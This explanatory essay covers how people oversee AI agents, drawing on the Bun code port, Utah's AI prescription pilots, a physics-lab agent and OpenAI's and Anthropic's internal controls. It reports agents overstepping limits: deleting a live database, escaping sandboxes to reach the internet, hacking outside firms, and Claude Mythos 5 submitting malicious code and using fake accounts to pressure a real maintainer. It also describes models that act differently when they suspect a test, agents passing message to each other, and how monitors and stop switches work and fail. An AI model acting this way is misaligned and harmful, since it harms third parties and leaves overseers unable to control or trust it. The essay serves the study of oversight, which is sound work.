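Tests were the main substitute for reading the code line by line. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig or Rust, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running, since an agent could have "passed" by skipping them. The tests mattered more than the AI reviewers because the reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code and might have missed the same mistakes.

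Version control recorded about 6,500 sets of changes, so engineers could trace a fault or return to earlier code. They also released the new version in stages. Sumner merged it into Bun's main code on 14 May but at first offered it to users only as a test version. Claude Code began using it on 17 June. Prisma, a company that hosts software, found that the new version perfectly handled problems it had had with the old one. The stable release, Bun 1.4, came later.

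These checks did not catch everything. By July the port had introduced 19 known regressions, faults absent from the old version, and Bun's engineers had fixed them all. One occurred because a safety check also did some necessary work. Rust leaves such checks out of release builds, the versions made for users, so that work was skipped there, while the developers' debugging builds kept the check and ran normally. Remote Agent's deadlock had similarly appeared in space after thousands of harmless runs on the ground.

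Bun's port to Rust is strong evidence that an agent can do a very large job without anyone reading all its code, but translation is unusually easy to check because the old program defines what the new one should do. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, by Gergely of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, points out that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a large budget. A team building a new product may have none of these, and has no existing tests for features that haven't been built yet.

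### When the agent can reach live data

PocketOS had none of Bun's protections when its agent deleted the live customer database. Software tests can't show whether a company still needs a database, and version control, which keeps old copies of code, doesn't back up customers' bookings. The command also took effect on the live system at once, without a staged release. Railway eventually recovered the data, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

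PocketOS had not realised how much access the token gave, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. The Verge advises caution about some details because they come from the agent's own account, and a chatbot's explanation of its behaviour can be wrong. Railway, however, confirmed the deletion.

Better models still make such mistakes. In July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab.

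Auto mode might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic's list of actions that auto mode is designed to block includes a very similar case, in which an agent runs into a login problem and searches for other credentials. But the filter misses some harmful actions, and PocketOS was using a different coding tool, Cursor. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. If the token had worked only in the test area, the agent could not have deleted the live database.

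## How OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their own strongest agents

AI companies use stronger agents internally than the ones they sell, and sometimes run far more of them than any customer does. These agents may work for days without a person approving their steps. The public gets the same models later, under tighter limits, or not at all. In the summer of 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded the limits people had set for them, and both companies have since changed how they train, test or release models.

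### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. That month, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

If every agent worked the whole time, the run totaled 880,000 agent-hours. One person watching one agent at a time for 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to see it all. Approving each action would also be impractical. If, for illustration, each agent took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to approve it, the run would have produced 52.8 million requests, or about 73 working years of approvals. Anthropic's testers were already missing most dangerous commands after 50 requests, which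 this reviewer would reach in under ten minutes.

OpenAI could do without approvals because a computer can check a mathematical proof and reject a false one, and a wrong turn wastes only computing time. Tests similarly took the place of reading the code in the Bun port. But a proof checker would not detect if the agents had broken into another company's server while looking for the proof, so somebody still has to monitor them or limit what they can reach.

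OpenAI cites the run as one reason it tightly controls research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's safety measures. Research can involve far larger groups of agents than public use does. It also involves models that have not finished their safety training, and training produces huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

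### What OpenAI's agents did inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to it. It often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

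In one job, the model had instructions to post results only to OpenAI's internal chat. But the public benchmark it was working on required participants to publish on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed the benchmark's rules. After about an hour, it found a way around the restrictions meant to keep it off outside sites and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it. The disclosure did little harm.

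In another job, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps. OpenAI points out that each step in such a series can look acceptable by itself. A person approving them one at a time might have accepted them all. OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It did not publish the share they caught, and it describes the set of replays as small.

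OpenAI then restored limited access. On 20 July it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since, but that statement covered only one model in one kind of use. Earlier in July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had got past the controls meant to cut them off from the internet. They broke into some of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible, and that agents that engineers had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

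The models tried to hack Hugging Face, which was not part of their test. It was a hacking test, so it is not surprising that they tried to hack something.

### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. The model was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally available models.

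In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) describes this as an attempted supply-chain attack. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system and then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge by several models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten of them. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, which is 21% of its 43 runs. If those 43 were all part of the review, the other models did so in one of the remaining 79 runs.

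The choice of model evidently mattered a great deal. The test conditions mattered too, and AISI acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". The agent could not have contacted the maintainer without an internet connection. AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and no longer enables internet access by default.

Mythos 5 may have thought that everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the situation in a simulated copy of the test. They report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

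AISI reported that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. If the model had attacked because it mistakenly believed the target was simulated, that information should have reduced the attacks, unless the model didn't believe it. The reasoning about simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause, though nobody can be sure what role it played. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the original incident "a severe form of dishonesty". Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

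Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the drop in attacks comes from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### When a model suspects a test

Models have since become more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cohen's argument that nobody can safely test a long-term planning agent rests on this problem, although a model that considers that it might be in a test does not necessarily behave differently.

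Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The new model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also more often produced text saying it might be in a test than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

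Mythos 5.2's low score could be due entirely to its suspecting that it was being tested. Suppose it misbehaved at Mythos 5's rate of 39% when it did not suspect a test, and never misbehaved when it did. It would then score 3.1% if it suspected a test in about 92% of scenarios, since 39% of the remaining 8% is about 3.1%. AISI measured a suspicion rate of 96%, though in a different test, so the numbers alone don't rule out this explanation.

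Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the same sandbox, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, though it presumably voiced less suspicion that it was being tested. This is some evidence that suspicion doesn't explain most of the improvement. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

It would help most to measure how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary work. Its good behaviour in tests might carry over to real use if it has that suspicion nearly all the time there too, but if it is suspicious only in tests, the results provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

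If an agent suspects it is being tested, that weakens good results more than bad ones. An agent that behaves well may be doing so because it thinks someone is watching, but one that attacks someone has still shown that it can. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

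OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, says the company slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller training jobs continued. The new monitoring also uses computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

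OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The July incident is a good argument for that rule, since it was caused mainly by a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A model that reaches the Critical level can still be released, and Astra was on the market by 11 September.

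In another escape on 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network setting during a task that involved searching for information. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused for the second time, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent barriers.

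Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*). Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

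This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's internal reviews can stop a product, although the delay was fairly short and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. The episode also shows that tests still catch some problems, since a model that hid its faults perfectly would have passed.

### Staged access and a faster stop

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the system that resulted from these incidents. A model now goes through three stages and must pass a safety review before moving from one to the next.

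| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

During research, OpenAI trains its strongest models without live internet access. Three layers of isolation separate them from the outside world, and OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break through these layers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

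OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that people can also use to stop jobs. It cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The cutoff happens on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the system fails, the model's output stops too. Like Remote Agent's cutoff, the system is outside the agent's control. Stopping a research agent is also easier than stopping a spacecraft that is braking into orbit, because a halted job usually loses only time.

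But a fast switch would not have helped much on 20 September, because most of the delay came after a person had started investigating. The automatic stop addresses that delay better than the 35-second limit does. Even a stop within 35 seconds would have been too slow to prevent the deletion at PocketOS. For fast and irreversible actions, OpenAI has to rely on keeping the agent away from anything valuable.

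It can do that during research but not during internal deployment, when the model can reach the internet and the company's chat, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before deploying a model internally, the company tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. For example, a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Some tests replay records of employees' coding work to see how the new model would have behaved. Employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must normally also use an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them, much like the filter in Claude Code's auto mode.

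Moving a model out of isolation is probably the weakest point in OpenAI's system. OpenAI says developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but one stage later it relies on alignment much more heavily, for agents that can change the company's own code. Between the two stages, a model goes through safety training and passes a set of tests, which become less informative as models get better at recognising them. Monitoring throughout reduces the risk, but OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in real use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed.

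### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced its own limits on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three changes to the company's schedule:

1. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft.
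2. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
3. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted a higher standard than it had at the time. According to Amodei, the delay did not follow an incident, unlike OpenAI's pauses. Smaller-scale research has continued.

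The pause on releases does little to restrict Anthropic's own agents, because the company's staff can keep using models that the public can't buy. Filters against misuse are meant to stop customers from using a model for things like cyberattacks. Both measures protect the public from dangerous users, but not from an agent that misbehaves in Anthropic's own systems.

The 14-day wait is more relevant because it covers internal use. If a model has a hidden fault, its developers would want to find it before the model helps build its successor, which might inherit the fault. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that AI does not yet develop new generations of AI by itself, but that agents can already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Two weeks may be enough to find a fault that appears in tests or in other work.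 It is less likely to reveal a fault that appears only during long research tasks, because the wait postpones those tasks.

### Writing down why a model is safe

OpenAI also wants developers to explain in writing why a training run is safe before they continue it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that such documents should be a requirement for any frontier reinforcement learning run and should ideally amount to a safety case. A very short one, with a claim, the evidence for it and the gap that remains, might read:

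- **Claim:** The model can't reach the internet while it is training.
- **Evidence:** Engineers have placed three separate barriers between the model and the internet. The company's strongest existing models spent a month trying to get through and failed.
- **Gap:** The new model may become more capable than the ones that tested the barriers, and might find a route they missed.

Reviewers can then decide whether the gap is acceptable. They might ask for another round of attacks halfway through training, or require the company to stop once the new model outperforms the old ones at hacking. If the gap weren't written down, they might see three barriers and a month of failed attacks and conclude that nothing more was needed.

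A safety case can still be wrong if the people writing it overlook something. If OpenAI had written one in early September, it might well have claimed that the training systems were isolated, because nobody had noticed the faulty network setting. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of models behaves in new and complex ways. By November, OpenAI had begun to introduce them.

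Under the OpenAI framework, the people who judge the argument all belong to the company, which loses money when a model is late. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let outsiders look at their internal work. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

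OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four organisations that study the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees a scope with OpenAI, works in a secure environment on the company's premises and discloses conflicts of interest. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

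These arrangements improve on testing a finished model from outside, because an assessor who can question staff and see how monitoring works can check much that a test of the model would never reveal. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that outside testers had found gaps in those systems. OpenAI let METR publish that finding, which suggests the publication terms allow at least some unflattering results.

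METR is a nonprofit and, unlike the regulators that bank examiners work for, has no legal power to order a company to change what it does. It can warn the public, but the company decides whether to act. A delayed report might also come too late to influence that decision, since companies sometimes release models within weeks of testing them.

A developer can also choose to skip a government test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The release came about a month after AISI first reported on the July incident, but the timing doesn't prove that the two were connected.

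### Are voluntary limits enough?

Critics object that the companies wrote these limits themselves and that the pauses are too short. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and its second eleven days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

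There are good reasons to expect such a large loss. Anthropic's researchers keep working at a smaller scale, so the postponed run may start from better methods and catch up. Other companies don't stop, and one of them might reach a dangerous capability first. The estimate comes from a very uncertain model of how AI research will progress, so the exact number of days deserves little weight.

Lifland calls Anthropic's steps a move in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have nearly that long a lead over China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an agreement, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race.

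The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to stay near the front of the industry and adopt good safety practices that rivals then copy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that rivals copy this too. He believes the safety practices at the top are "still woefully inadequate", and if so, the world gets faster development and protections that won't work.

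Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

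Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right about the six weeks. Amodei is describing how much of its lead Anthropic risks, and six weeks is a large share of a lead of a few months. The forecasters are describing how much extra time the rest of the world gets. The best argument for rules that cover the whole industry is that one company can lose much of its lead by delaying and still give everyone else almost no time to prepare.

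The companies agree with their critics on that point. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory national requirements. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the most advanced models. A company gives up little by supporting a law before legislators write the details, so the test will be whether it still supports one that would delay its own products.

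Agreement between the companies might come sooner than a law. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, though consensus may be hard to reach. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and that under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do.

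OpenAI wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start, because nobody can approve every step 10,000 agents take, and tests are becoming less reliable. But the proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

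## Oversight that loosens as evidence accumulates

OpenAI's proposal doesn't yet specify what a developer would have to show before building a more capable model. Utah regulators have had to answer a similar question about a much smaller decision, whether software may prescribe acne treatment without a doctor. They set the conditions before the software treated anyone. A physics laboratory at Stanford University also set conditions in advance for an agent that runs experiments.

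### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. An adult in Utah proves their identity in the company's app, answers questions about their medical history and scans their face from five angles. The software then scores the acne's severity and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Other patients can get a prescription within about 15 minutes.

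According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can select and prescribe only treatments that people approved beforehand, all of them applied to the skin. This leaves it very little to plan, so even an excellent result would be little help in deciding whether to trust an agent with open-ended planning.

Physicians do less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages from the company's announcement:

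1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

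ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and weekly samples in the third, but the order is the same. The AI can move to the next stage only if it has agreed with physicians 95% of the time, no patient has had a serious adverse event, and the state has approved the move in writing.

Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so the 95% target is not very demanding. The target also treats all disagreements alike, though one might concern the strength of a cream and another a patient whose "acne" is a different disease. The ban on serious adverse events should catch harm from a missed diagnosis, but a missed diagnosis can take longer than 12 weeks to come to light.

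The first stage also can't show how often the AI would harm patients by itself, since physicians can block a bad prescription before anyone uses it. The state has to look at the prescriptions that physicians blocked to learn that. The physicians aren't entirely independent, since one of those overseeing the pilot, Zaid Fadul, is Nolla's chief medical adviser.

From the second stage on, nobody is in the loop for an individual prescription. Nobody is really on the loop either, because a reviewer who finds a mistake days later can't stop a treatment the patient has already started. That seems tolerable for acne creams, because a patient can usually stop using one and can message a physician through the app at any time. The same oversight schedule would be reckless for a drug that can do permanent harm in one dose.

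Some of the protections don't depend on the software's accuracy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its approved proposal and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The state relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that it doesn't endorse the product. It can't waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

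### Utah's earlier pilots for renewals

Utah started with an easier task in January 2026, when it allowed the company Doctronic to use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. TownLift's *Utah’s new health pilot puts AI in charge of some prescription refills* (2026) reports that the pilot covered 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. The Utah Department of Commerce has published the thresholds specific to another company's renewal pilot, Legion's.

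| Company | Task | Physician approves beforehand | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals | First 250 in each drug class | About 10% sampled |
| Legion | Renewals | First 250, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 all reviewed, with over 99% agreement, then monthly samples |
| Nolla | First prescriptions for acne | First 100 patients, with 95% agreement | All reviewed for up to 500 patients, then samples |

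The Doctronic figures come from Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Nolla faces the loosest thresholds even though a first prescription, unlike a renewal, requires a diagnosis. This is probably because its drugs can do less damage. Legion's AI must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania, and mistakes with such patients can be fatal.

About three months after Doctronic's pilot launched, physicians were still authorising every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

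In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight.

In early results that the State of Utah presented to the board, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Such agreement rates are hard to interpret, because even a very good AI can't score much higher unless clinicians agree with it more than with their colleagues. The state also removed one drug from the list and arranged for outsiders to validate the company's data. Both are good signs, since a staged pilot is only useful if somebody is prepared to tighten it.

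### HERA, an agent that runs physics experiments

*HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with far more freedom. The agent, also called HERA, is built on Claude Code and measures tiny devices made of graphene, sheets of carbon one atom thick, at temperatures near absolute zero. A human operator supplies the question and the limits, and HERA decides what to measure, writes the code that drives the instruments and interprets the data.

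*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks scientific agents by how much of the research cycle they can complete without a person intervening. HERA would probably reach the third of its four levels, which covers physical experiments. Agents at the fourth level set the research agenda.

The operator hands over control in a fixed procedure:

1. The operator runs code that sets the device's safety limits. A setting outside them produces an error before any hardware responds.
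2. The operator grants autonomy by sending a phrase named in the instructions.
3. HERA checks the equipment without changing anything, for instance that the magnet is at zero field. Autonomy begins only if every check passes.
4. HERA takes measurements by itself, apart from operations that the instructions ban or reserve for the operator's consent.
5. If anything suggests a danger to the device or the equipment, HERA stops and messages the operator. It can't resume until the operator grants autonomy again.

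The operator can also interrupt a measurement or withdraw autonomy at any time. Gomez and colleagues write that HERA never changes a safety limit. It is less clear what would happen if it tried, because HERA can run commands on the control computer without approval. The rule may depend partly on the agent complying with it, as the written rules at PocketOS did.

In the main trial, HERA had to work out how the carbon layers in two devices were stacked. An expert had already measured both devices and sealed the answers. HERA's answers matched the expert's on both, with the same level of confidence. It finished one device in about 13 hours without intervention.

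On the other device, HERA stopped during an early check because a leakage current was rising faster than the voltage, though the voltage was still within limits. It waited 11.4 hours overnight until the operator judged the leak acceptable. The stop proved unnecessary, but it is one of the more reassuring events in the study because no fixed limit required it. The only loss was time, as is usually the case when a rover waits in safe mode.

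HERA had a library of the laboratory's methods and rules of evidence. To test how much the library mattered, the researchers ran four more sessions on the second device, two of them with only the software tools. The expert then rated how much supervision the same agent should have next time.

| Device and model | Library | Interventions before the answer | Matched the expert | Supervision next time |
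|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Claude Fable 5 | Full | 1 | Yes | Check every decision |
| 2, Claude Fable 5 | Full | 0 | Yes | Just read the draft |
| 2, Claude Fable 5, repeat | Full | 0 | Yes | Check the analysis |
| 2, Claude Opus 5 | Full | 0 | Yes, with less confidence | Check the analysis |
| 2, Claude Fable 5 | Tools only | 0 | Yes | Check every decision |
| 2, Claude Opus 5 | Tools only | 1 | No | Don't leave it alone with the equipment |

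HERA identified the right stacking in five of the six sessions, but the expert would have handed over the equipment freely after only one of them. Fable 5 with only the tools got the right answer from data that didn't properly support it. It also needed no intervention before its conclusion, so intervention counts can miss cases where somebody should have stepped in. The grades are the judgment of one expert, who helped design HERA. A second expert graded some of the same claims and gave the same mark 65% of the time.

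Before these sessions, HERA had spent six sessions looking for superconductivity (electrical conduction without resistance) in a different device. In the second, it searched only part of the permitted range and wrongly concluded that the device did not superconduct. The operator was running every measurement by hand in that session but did not stop the incomplete search. One message from the operator afterwards corrected the mistake. The laboratory added guidance to cover the whole range before reaching a negative conclusion, and in the last session HERA found and measured the superconductivity in under 13 hours with no interventions.

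The operator also controls what HERA learns from these mistakes. A second agent reviews each session and proposes changes to the library or to HERA's instructions, and the operator accepts or rejects each one.

### What a clean record proves

If an AI system fails in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are similar and independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3%, the chance of no failures in 100 cases is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 100 cases without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%.

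For other numbers, p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. It is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases with no failure | Where the number comes from | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | HERA's sessions in autonomous mode | 18% |
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 250 | Legion's first stage | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla's second stage | 0.6% |
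| 1,000 | Legion's second stage | 0.3% |
| 3 million | None of these | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A rate of 0.6% is fine for a mild rash but would be terrible for permanent injury, since it allows six injuries in every 1,000 patients. Nolla's second stage treats at most 500 patients in eight weeks, so collecting three million cases at that pace would take about 920 years. Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too high for agents that act constantly. If the 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem took 52.8 million actions, as in the earlier illustration, that rate would mean about 53 failures in less than four days.

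Sampling makes rare failures even harder to find. If Nolla's AI makes ten serious mistakes in the third stage and a physician reviews a random 10% of prescriptions, there is a 35% chance that the sample contains none of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but it can miss a wrong diagnosis because the patient may have no side effects to report.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If only two of Nolla's first 100 patients had very dark skin, the record would provide almost no evidence of how well the software reads such skin. Doctronic's rule of 250 renewals *in each drug class* handles this sensibly, because a good record with blood pressure pills doesn't count towards a different kind of drug. The work of an agent that plans freely doesn't divide neatly into such classes. HERA needed new guidance, and two corrections to it, before it could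 find a superconductor by itself, so its success with graphene stacking is little evidence of how it would do on a third problem. Sometimes past results are a poor guide even to the same task. In three development sessions with the same instructions and an unchanged library, HERA reached different conclusions about the same device.

Strictly speaking, the count should go back to zero when a developer updates the model. Feng and co-authors propose autonomy certificates that would have to be renewed after a change of tools, for much the same reason. Few companies will repeat a whole pilot for every update, but they can replay old cases. Gomez and colleagues gave six models the records of an earlier HERA session and asked each to design the next measurement, 300 times in all. This tested newer models without risking any equipment, though only on a single decision.

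If an agent behaves differently when watched, the calculation fails, because its record covers only its behaviour in tests. Gomez and colleagues therefore searched HERA's instructions for words such as "benchmark" that might reveal that someone would compare its answer with a known one. This is much less of a concern with Nolla's software, which picks from a short list. But physicians probably review more carefully in a pilot that regulators and reporters are following.

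For severe failures, then, it is better to limit what the system can do than to wait for a long record without failures. Engineers can test the block meant to stop Doctronic's software from dispensing controlled drugs by trying to get past it, without waiting for three million renewals. A safety case can combine such tests with the record and list the dangers that neither covers.

### What EU law asks of an overseer

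Utah negotiates conditions with each company. The European Union's AI Act instead sets general duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person responsible must be able to:

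- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

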